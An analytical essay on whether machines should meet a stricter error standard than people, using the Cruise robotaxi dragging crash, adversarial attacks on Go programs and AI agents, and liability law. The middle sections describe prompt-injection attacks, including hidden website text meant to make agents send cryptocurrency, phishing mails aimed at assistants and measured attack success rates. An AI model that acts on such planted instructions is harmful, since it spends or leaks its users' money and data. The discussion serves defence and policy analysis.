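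Less than a tenth of a second later, the car set off again with her underneath. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash for a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise had hired to investigate its dealings with regulators. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out to one side, so the software recorded a side collision. It was designed to stay put after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error led the software to reject its position as a place to stop.

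The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The car stopped only because her body held back a wheel, and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. She survived with severe injuries.

On the first collision, Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another second or so to brake, which together is longer than the 2.9 seconds available. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is more critical. It argues that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, but it did not send the brake command until half a second later. It had also sped up towards the crosswalk while she was still in its lane. No human could have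 braked within 0.78 seconds, so in the first collision the car fell short mainly of what a machine could do.

Driving on was different. According to Exponent, an alert and attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have continued without investigating. The argument is about this kind of error, and the safeguards were poorly suited to it. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, which is quick for humans, but the car was already moving. It was pulling over as a safety measure, meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. The check that finally stopped it was not designed to detect a person.

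But the relevant comparison is with the average driver, not an attentive one. The Nissan's driver also failed to stop and help, and the human record includes hit-and-run drivers. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. In Waymo's analysis, human drivers would have a crash with a serious injury or a death about once every 4.7 million miles. On these figures, the fault alone would cause between a twentieth and a half as many serious crashes per mile as human drivers do from all causes. The comparison is rough, since the cities and definitions differ and Cruise made its own estimate. Cruise's cars had also driven only a little over five million miles before the crash, which suggests that the higher risk is more likely. Even so, a fleet with this horrible fault could be safer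 than human drivers if it had few other serious crashes.

### When strange errors are easier to catch

Some strange errors are so absurd that they need no special safeguard, as long as a competent person sees the machine's output before it takes effect. A pharmacist will probably notice a prescription for a drug that doesn't exist, and most people know to ignore one chatbot's advice to put glue on pizza. A safeguard is still needed when the output looks normal, like a number with one wrong digit in the middle, or when there is no time to act. Anyone watching the Cruise car would have known that it should stop, but the dragging was over within about seven seconds.

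A machine whose errors differ from a person's can also be a better partner than another person. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and language models on 200 Dutch word puzzles. On the 43 puzzles where all three human judgements were wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 72.5% of the time. The model may just be better at finding and judging candidate answers, so this doesn't prove that it thinks differently. Models also did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But someone stuck on one of those 43 puzzles would have gained more from the model than from a second person like themselves.

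The gain depends on what happens when the partners disagree. Suppose a doctor and a program each get 10% of yes-or-no diagnoses wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, and they disagree in 18%. A specialist who settles 80% of the disagreements correctly brings the pair's error rate down to 1% + 3.6% = 4.6%. If the hospital settles them by tossing a coin, the error rate is 1% + 9% = 10%, the same as either partner alone.

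This seems to conflict with the example of the pharmacists, who caught fewer errors because the program's were unfamiliar. The difference is in how people check. Someone who reviews a finished answer has to decide where to look, and experience with human errors can lead them to look in the wrong places. They don't need to know what kind of error to expect if they work out their own answer first and then compare the two. Hospitals can therefore get much of the benefit of a program that makes different errors from doctors by having the doctor and the program read a scan separately, though this takes more of the doctor's time than a quick review.

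### What fades with experience and what does not

Part of the problem is that the errors are new. Pharmacists who see the program's errors every week will learn what to look for, and in the table above, raising the share they catch from 60% to 75% reduces the required k from 4 to 2.5. Engineers learn too. When Cruise filed its recall a month after the crash, it had already written an update that it said would have kept the car where it was.

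People can learn only from errors they hear about, so demanding full incident reports is a form of strictness that makes errors less novel. Malik, a technology writer and investor, notes that aviation became reliable through decades of documented accidents. Cruise's written report to the federal regulator left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff meant to mislead regulators. But according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, the company later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of submitting a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

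Learning a machine's habits is also harder than learning a colleague's, because an update can change them overnight. Some surprises will always remain. Cruise staff called the idea that the car should have kept track of the woman through such a crash an "insane hypothetical", although it had just happened. *Trustworthy AI* calls the odd mistakes of machine learning systems "strange errors", and argues that because of them a reliable AI deserves less confidence than an equally reliable human expert. This is convincing when the reliability figure comes from a trial without the usual safeguards or with few unusual cases. It is less convincing once a machine has a long record in normal use, because that record already includes the harm from its strange errors, except those too rare to have happened yet.

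Safeguards can remain unsuited to a machine's errors long after people have learned to expect those errors. Even if everyone knows that a program gets single digits wrong, a check on length will miss those errors until somebody replaces it. The new check may be one that no human would tolerate. For example, Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a language model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, because a machine doesn't get annoyed.

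A regulator can measure the mismatch by testing the machine together with its safeguards. A hospital could plant both familiar and unexpected errors among real prescriptions and compare the share of each that pharmacists catch, removing any they miss before they reach a patient. Until someone has done this, a lower permitted error rate for the machine is a reasonable stopgap, as it is for conditions in which the machine has not been tested.

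For the Cruise fault, a simple extra rule would have worked better than any limit on error rates. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. This rule would have prevented the dragging, whichever kind of collision the software recorded. Some cars would block traffic after harmless bumps, and Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier blockages pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly. But collisions are much rarer than dark traffic lights in a blackout, so a remote team could normally respond to each car within moments.

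## Does the possibility of deliberate attack justify a higher bar?

The faults in Waymo's and Cruise's cars did their harm by accident, when a blackout or a collision happened to trigger them. Someone who wants a machine to fail doesn't have to wait for an accident. They can look for inputs that it gets wrong and supply those. An average error rate is then a poor guide, because it describes cases that nobody chose. If a is the share of cases in which someone is trying to mislead the system, then

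expected error = (1 − a) × ordinary error + a × error under attack

Suppose a shop is considering a program to replace the clerks who decide on refund requests. (The numbers here are invented.) The clerks get 4% of honest requests wrong and approve 20% of the requests that fraudsters design to mislead them. The program gets only 2% of honest requests wrong but approves 60% of those designed to mislead it.

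| Share of requests that are attacks | Clerks' error rate | Program's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 7.8% |

The program does worse than the clerks once attacks exceed about 4.8% of requests. The formula has the same form as the one for unfamiliar cases, such as a car driving in snow. Unlike snow, though, attacks become more frequent when the system handles them badly, because fraudsters come more often to a system that pays them.

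If a refund is worth $50, an attempt to defraud a clerk brings in $10 on average, which isn't worth the effort if it takes half an hour that the fraudster values at $15. Finding a trick that works on the program might cost $1,000, but each use after that costs almost nothing and brings in $30 on average, so the fraudster profits from the 34th use. The same shop could therefore face almost no attacks with clerks, but have attacks make up 10% of requests with the program. The fair comparison is then between the clerks' error rate of 4% and the program's 7.8%, which are in different rows of the table.

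A trial is unlikely to reveal this, because people have little reason to attack a program that cannot yet pay out. The 2% measured in the trial can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to the program's first year in use.

### How often do attacks succeed in tests?

An adversarial input is one designed to mislead a system. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that an image classifier could misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Many of the altered pictures also misled classifiers that the team had trained separately.

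The board game Go gives the clearest example of a machine that is highly skilled in ordinary play but fails under deliberate attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human. The programs did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and win consistently without a computer's help, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

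A buyer also can't tell from ratings of ordinary play whether a defence has made a Go program harder to trick. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) estimates that one defended version is only 107 rating points weaker than the original, a gap at which it would still score about 35% against the original.

The recent evidence mostly concerns agents, which are language models that can act for a user, such as by sending emails or changing files. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5%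 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored higher on a hard science test were successfully attacked only slightly less often, and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

Newer models do much better against known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1, reports that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. But fixed attacks are the easiest to defend against, and the results were very different when an automated attacker could adapt to the test.

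| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without special safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacker, coding | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Stronger adaptive attacker, coding | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Adaptive attacker, using a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Attacks prepared against an older model, web browsing | 2.6% | 0% |

The 56.9% arose because a filter meant to prevent misuse for hacking passed about 64% of the requests in that test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack went through that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had in effect let attacks bypass another safeguard, which is a good reason to test the whole product and not just its newest model.

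OpenAI's results also vary with the kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that a user typed in directly, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material the agent reads. OpenAI says the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust.

These percentages don't measure the chance that an agent in use will cause harm on a given day. In the competition, attackers could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they needed to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the resulting rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The adaptive attacker had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it was tested on, and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more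 likely.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have started trying to manipulate AI agents through text planted in websites and emails. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks. In October, Barracuda, another security company, found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

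These reports show that *a* is no longer zero for agents that can spend money or read private mail, but not how large it is or how many attempts succeed. A security company also searches for attacks and has an interest in publicising the ones it finds.

### Rehearsing on a copy

People can be tricked too, so a machine's vulnerability to attack is not enough to justify a stricter standard. Two differences between attacking a machine and deceiving a person matter more.

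An attacker can practise on a machine in private. A con artist who tries 200 stories on the same bank clerk will probably get arrested, but anyone who can download a model, or open an account with the company that runs it, may be able to try 200 versions of an attack before using one on a victim. VentureBeat reports that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 would have been practically certain, so some targets were evidently much harder than others. An attacker who rehearses can find out which targets to avoid.

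Software can also rehearse attacks. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers in a replica of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans found one in 13%. Developers can also use such a tool to find weaknesses and train against them before release.

The other difference is that a rehearsed attack works on more than one victim. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which would compromise every agent that summarises it. That is slightly too pessimistic, because an attack doesn't always work twice, even on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models and reran them on the same models, at least half worked again. At that rate, the email would still compromise at least 500 inboxes. An attacker can also choose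 when to exploit a shared fault that might otherwise go years without being triggered.

Switching to another company's model gives only partial protection. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Contestants could adapt a trick from one model to the next, which may have inflated the overlap.

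### People are easy to attack too

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts the total losses at $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, and counts 191,561 complaints of phishing or spoofing and 89,129 of extortion. The Record's *FBI* adds that fraud made up 45% of the complaints and 85% of the losses, or about $39,000 per fraud complaint. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes that an unknown number of victims never report. The FBI's figures also leave out bribes paid in person.

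The totals show that attacks on people are common and profitable, but they don't give an error rate because nobody counts the failed attempts. Most victims also aren't professionals whose colleagues check their work. A study at UC San Diego Health offers a better comparison. Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees over eight months, and more than half clicked on at least one link. Clicking a link doesn't necessarily lead to a theft, but people too become much more vulnerable when an attacker can keep trying.

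Machines are safer than humans from some attacks, because a program can't be bribed or threatened. But an attacker can still bribe or threaten the engineers who maintain it, and an engineer who gives in could compromise every copy.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent with a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker now and then, so it limits how much the worker can give away. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent that a human in a similar position should have. In an earlier post quoted by Fortune (2025), it likened prompt injection to scams, which are "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

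The Decoder objects that this comparison is misleading, because scams exploit human inattention and trust while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. For someone setting a standard, the kind of flaw matters less than how often an attack works and how easily the attacker can repeat it. The objection has some force on repeatability, because every copy of the model has the same technical flaw, while employees differ in what they fall for.

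Controls designed for people therefore need some adjustment before they suit a machine. A limit of $500 a day works well for one clerk. If a shop runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with the same limit, a single trick could cost it $500,000 in a day, so the limit has to cover all the copies together.

### A requirement that depends on the prize

Demanding fewer ordinary errors does almost nothing to reduce the errors that attacks cause. Even if the refund program made no mistakes on honest requests, its error rate would still be 6% when 10% of requests are attacks, which is worse than the clerks' rate under the same attacks. The shop would do better to make attacks unprofitable. If it notices the trick and blocks it within 30 uses, the fraudster earns about $900, less than the $1,000 spent finding the trick. Fraudsters who expect this have no reason to start, and the program goes back to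 making half as many errors as the clerks, even though 60% of attacks would still succeed if anyone tried them.

The same control would be useless for a program that approves payments of $50,000, where the first success more than covers the attacker's costs. That program needs a check before the money leaves, such as a phone call to the customer. A regulator can set a security requirement in this way, according to what an attacker stands to gain, and leave the permitted rate of ordinary errors where it was. (Who should pay when an attack succeeds anyway is a matter of liability.)

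The requirement should include tests by attackers who adapt to the system, because Fable 5.1's results show that a good score against fixed attacks can mean little. It should also stay in force after the system has built up a good record. Ten years without an incident are decent evidence about mechanical faults, but an attacker may not have found a working attack yet, or may be waiting until more money passes through the system.

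The possibility of attack is a weak reason for a higher bar when nobody gains from a wrong answer. A patient with a sore knee wants the X-ray program to be right, and a vandal with access to the hospital's images could do plenty of damage without misleading the program. Driverless cars are an intermediate case. Someone can make one car stop, but they can also throw a stone at a car with a human driver, and neither earns them much money. The serious danger is a remote attack on the whole fleet, which calls for strict security but not a lower rate of ordinary crashes.

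The incentive to attack a machine can also change while the machine stays the same. If an insurer began paying for knee operations based on a hospital program's X-ray readings, a clinic could profit from misleading the program, which would then need protection against fraud.

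## Does it matter that a machine cannot be blamed, and can liability take the place of blame?

A shop can question a clerk who approves a fraudulent refund, and dismiss the clerk if the explanation is bad enough. It can switch off a program that makes the same mistake, but nobody can make the program feel ashamed or sorry. Many people want a human to be responsible when a mistake could injure someone, as Ploug and colleagues found in Denmark.

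Blaming someone means treating them as having done wrong. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, and it can fall on a company that did nothing wrong. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, note that civil liability usually leads to compensation and criminal liability usually leads to prison, which punishes the offender and protects the public. A machine's maker or insurer can pay compensation, though the machine itself can't be imprisoned.

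### The responsibility gap

The philosophical argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. This principle works well for ordinary products. For example, the person who lit a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

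A machine that learns can create a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which no person seems fairly blameworthy because the machine made the decision. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that keeps adapting to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings, and nobody in the building gave it a wrong command.

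The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime that nobody ordered or foresaw, it seems unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer, and pointless to punish the weapon, which cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so armies should not use these weapons. In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". People who are harmed look for someone who deserves punishment, and they will find nobody more often as machines do more. Danaher feared that they would then punish scapegoats or lose faith in the law, though he also thought the gap might lead some people to question retribution itself.

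Unlike Matthias's lift, most machines now in use, such as driverless cars and X-ray programs, run a version that the developer has tested, and change only when the developer updates them. The developer can't predict each error, but knows that there will be some, can estimate how many, and decides whether to release the version. That decision can be careful or reckless, like a bus company's decision about whether to run buses with worn brakes. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

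Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap, because people can still demand explanations from those who built the machine, make them bear the costs and correct the machine. Peter Königs accepted in 2022 that gaps may exist but doubted that they are a problem. His doubt is hard to dismiss, because accidents that are nobody's fault are common. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, so society blames nobody and shares the cost through taxes or insurance. We respond in much the same way when a driver has a first, unforeseeable heart attack and kills a pedestrian.

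### Why would a missing culprit require fewer errors?

Even if machines do leave such gaps in responsibility, it doesn't follow that they should make fewer errors than people. Sparrow's argument doesn't show that they should, since it would forbid an autonomous weapon however few mistakes it made.

One reason blame might matter is deterrence. Human drivers take care partly because they fear prison and disgrace, and software has no such fear. But the human crash rate already includes whatever good that fear does. If human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles under threat of blame, and a machine has 2 without it, the machine is safer, and counting its lack of fear against it would be double counting. The people who run the company behind the machine still need deterring. If nobody can make them pay for crashes, they might cut next year's testing budget, and the machine's rate might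 rise from 2 to 5. A limit on errors would discourage such cuts, but so would charging the company for each crash, which would also reward it for going below the limit.

It may also matter that victims deserve to be told what happened and why, and to hear an admission of fault if there was any. A machine can't do this, but its makers often can, and with better evidence than a person's memory. Exponent's engineers reconstructed the Cruise crash in San Francisco to within fractions of a second, whereas the human driver who had first hit the woman fled. But it is hard to get companies to share such evidence. A stricter error limit could reduce the number of victims, but it wouldn't help the remaining victims find out what happened.

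The most direct answer is that harm is worse when nobody can be punished for it. Let u be how many times worse it is than the same harm with a culprit, and let b be the share of human-caused harms for which somebody is rightly blamed. If machine-caused harms never have a culprit, the machine has to meet

k = u / [b + (1 − b)u]

If every human-caused harm had a culprit, k would equal u, but some drivers are never found, and others make slips that anyone might make. With u = 2 and b = 0.3, k is 2/1.7, or about 1.2. Someone with these values would be indifferent between 100 deaths caused by machines and about 118 caused by people. They would in effect accept about 18 more deaths so that someone could be blamed for about 35 of the 118.

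That would be very hard to justify to the 18 people. Besides, retribution is a response to wrongdoing, not to harm alone. A drunk driver who kills someone deserves punishment. If a machine replaces that driver and kills someone through a fault that nobody could have foreseen, no crime has been committed, so nobody escapes a punishment they deserve. Some people would call the drunk driver's killing worse, and on that view u is less than 1. If a manager at the company did foresee the fault and ignored it, that manager is to blame. War may be different, because soldiers kill on purpose.

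### Whom do people blame?

Danaher's argument is partly a prediction about psychology, which experiments only partly support. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people about fatal crashes of cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was steering safely and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian, people blamed the second driver about equally whether it was a machine (roughly 82 on a 100-point scale in the first study) or a human (roughly 86). The machine's score combines blame for the car with blame for the company that made it.

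The results were different when the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so that both were at fault. If one was human and the other a machine, people blamed the human about 17 points more. A machine that was the main driver got an average blame rating of 68 when the second driver was also a machine, but only 57 when the second driver was human. A second study also found that people blamed a machine less when it shared control with a human. A third, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, found no such difference.

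Awad and colleagues therefore worried that juries would be too lenient with the makers of cars in which driver and machine share control, and suggested that federal safety rules might be necessary. Their study used short, invented stories, but the researchers also cite the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, after which much of the press coverage focused on an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a film.

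In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people on harmful decisions made by AI. Participants put a lot of blame on both developers and users. How much they blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who did blamed it as much as the humans. Having the AI give a simple explanation generally made no difference, but an openly discriminatory explanation increased the blame on developers and users, though not on the AI.

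So people seem to have little trouble finding someone to blame. A more likely problem is that they blame the wrong person, such as a supervisor who had no realistic chance to intervene, and overlook the company. Requiring a lower error rate from the machine would not correct this, because people would still blame the supervisor for the remaining errors.

### When does paying for harm make an error standard unnecessary?

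Liability can cover a victim's medical bills and lost income even if nobody did wrong, and it gives the company a financial reason to prevent the next accident. A lawsuit can also establish fault in public, because each side has to hand over documents. But most lawsuits settle before that happens, often on secret terms. A scheme that pays quickly and without argument may therefore reveal less about what went wrong than one that makes victims fight for compensation.

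The financial incentive can achieve much of what an error standard would. In an example with invented figures, a company's fleet would injure 100 people a year, each injury would do $200,000 of harm, and the company can choose any combination of five safety measures.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Injuries prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensor cleaning | $0.5 million | 20 | $4 million |
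| Extra radar | $3 million | 30 | $6 million |
| Lower speeds at night | $2 million | 15 | $3 million |
| Backup computer | $4 million | 10 | $2 million |
| A remote monitor for each car | $9 million | 15 | $3 million |

If the company has to pay for all the harm, it buys the first three measures, because each one costs less than the harm it prevents. It spends $5.5 million on them and pays $7 million for the 35 injuries that remain. No other combination of measures has a lower total cost for safety and injuries.

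Suppose human drivers would injure 80 people a year on the same roads. A limit of k = 2 would allow the company 40 injuries, which would change nothing because it is already at 35. A limit of k = 3.2 would allow 25, so the company would have to add the backup computer, spending $4 million to prevent $2 million of harm. If $200,000 is too little for an injury, raising the damages would be better than limiting errors, because the company would buy the backup voluntarily if each injury cost it more than $400,000.

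This assumes that the company pays for all the harm it does. If victims can trace only half of the injuries to the company, and courts award them 80% of the true harm, the company pays only 40 cents per dollar of harm. The extra radar then saves it $2.4 million in damages but costs $3 million. Driving more slowly at night saves $1.2 million and costs $2 million. The company pays only for the sensor cleaning, and its cars injure 80 people a year, as many as human drivers would. It passes an equal standard (k = 1) while leaving out two measures well worth their cost. A limit of 35 injuries, or k ≈ 2.3, would help here. So would multiplying damages by 2.5, which would make the company pay for the full harm on average.

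Harm is probably hardest to trace to a program's error in medicine. If a program misses a tumour, the patient may never find out that it was visible on the scan, or that a program read the scan at all. A lower error limit makes sense while such harm stays hidden. Better tracing would remove this reason for the limit, but a longer safety record would not.

Companies also cannot pay more than they own. Take a start-up worth $50 million whose software has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fleet-wide fault that does $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the start-up can expect to lose only 0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $2 million a year on a backup that would eliminate the risk. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer has enough capital and sets premiums that reflect the true risk. But an insurer may know no more than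 the regulator about a fault that has never happened, so direct rules on shared faults are useful even when the law makes companies liable for all the harm they cause.

Some companies pass the losses on by contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. Passing costs on through prices is usually less of a problem, and it can help by making dangerous services more expensive. But it can backfire if the law treats machines and people differently. Suppose human taxi drivers do 20 cents of harm per mile but pay for only 8 cents of it, because they carry little insurance and many victims never claim. A driverless taxi does 10 cents of harm per mile, and its operator pays for all of it. The driverless taxi is twice as safe, but liability adds 2 cents more per mile to its fare, so some passengers will choose the more dangerous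 ride. Holding only machines fully liable is therefore itself a stricter standard, because it means a harsher response to the same accident. The best way to remove the distortion is to make human drivers pay for more of the harm they do.

### Who pays under current law?

Britain has the simplest arrangement for victims. Since April 2021, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* has required insurers to pay when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless, but may get less if they were partly to blame. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that the vehicle's own driver can claim too, and that the insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The manufacturer's incentive to improve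 the car therefore depends partly on how often insurers try to recover money from it.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals more directly with blame. Under the Act, a person who sits ready to take over generally commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives itself. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for it, called an authorised self-driving entity, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. If the company breaks the rules, the government can order it to compensate road users, even for "annoyance". The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold important safety information, and provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. But Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) notes that much of this framework still depends on further regulations. By late July 2026, the main part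 in operation was the permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses.

The European Union requires victims to show that a product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Its *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) revises these rules and lets victims make other claims under national law, such as for breach of warranty. According to Inside Privacy, the rules now cover AI and other software, and victims can claim for psychological harm. Courts can also presume a defect in some cases, such as when a manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. This makes harm easier to trace, one of the conditions for liability to work.

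Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. In June, only about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German government adopted a draft in December 2025. In France, a parliamentary question about when the justice ministry would present a bill was still unanswered in early 2026, according to the *PLD Implementation Tracker*.

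ActuIA points out that the directive does not cover a customer's lost money, so it does not apply when an AI agent sends a payment to a fraudster. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament was divided over new rules in October 2026. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

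Product liability law in the United States varies by state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) describes Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Neither test compares the machine with the human it replaces. A driverless car could crash half as often as human drivers and still be defective if a reasonable design available when it was built would have been safer. The second test can therefore become stricter as engineers gain experience, even if human drivers stay the same.

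Florida also lets juries infer a defect from some malfunctions, which helps victims who cannot inspect the software. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that an appeals court kept this presumption when it upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded.

The best-known verdict against a carmaker concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane.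 The Chamber replies that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for an Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

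The jury put about two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver, as the experiments on shared control would suggest, but its verdict would still have Tesla pay 5.7 times its share of the harm, including punitive damages. By the reasoning about untraced injuries, this would be the right incentive if carmakers paid for only about one in six such harms. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share if it doesn't overturn the verdict. Tesla would then pay about $170 million, or four times its share, which would be right if carmakers paid for one in four. Nobody has shown which figure is closer to the truth. Compensation is also incomplete, because the driver's share is about $86 million, far more than almost any private driver could pay. Britain's insurer-first rule avoids that problem when a vehicle is driving itself.

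The Chamber also argues that such verdicts will stop companies from adding safety features. This worry is reasonable, even though the Chamber represents businesses that might be sued. If a feature prevents ten crashes and contributes to one, its maker may have to pay damages for that crash, and it earns nothing for preventing the others unless customers will pay more for the feature.

California has tried to fill a smaller legal gap. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law has let police send the company a notice of the violation. The notice itself carries no fine, but the Department of Motor Vehicles can use it as evidence when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit. For a company with thousands of cars, a permit restriction is a more serious threat than a traffic ticket.

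A more radical option is to compensate injured people without requiring proof of fault or a defect. A federal programme in the United States has done this for many vaccine injuries since 1988, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The model suits a technology that prevents much more harm than it causes but still injures a few people. A levy of 10 cents per mile would pay for all the harm done by the driverless taxis in the earlier example. But if every company paid the same levy, a company that halved its crashes would save nothing. The levy should therefore depend on each company's record. The scheme would also need independent investigators, because administrators who pay claims regardless of fault have little reason to find out what went wrong.

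### What does a fully compensated victim still deserve?

If a liability scheme paid every victim in full, most of the accountability argument for a lower error rate would disappear. The company would have a good financial reason to prevent accidents, and the victims of an unforeseeable fault could not reasonably complain that nobody went to prison for it.

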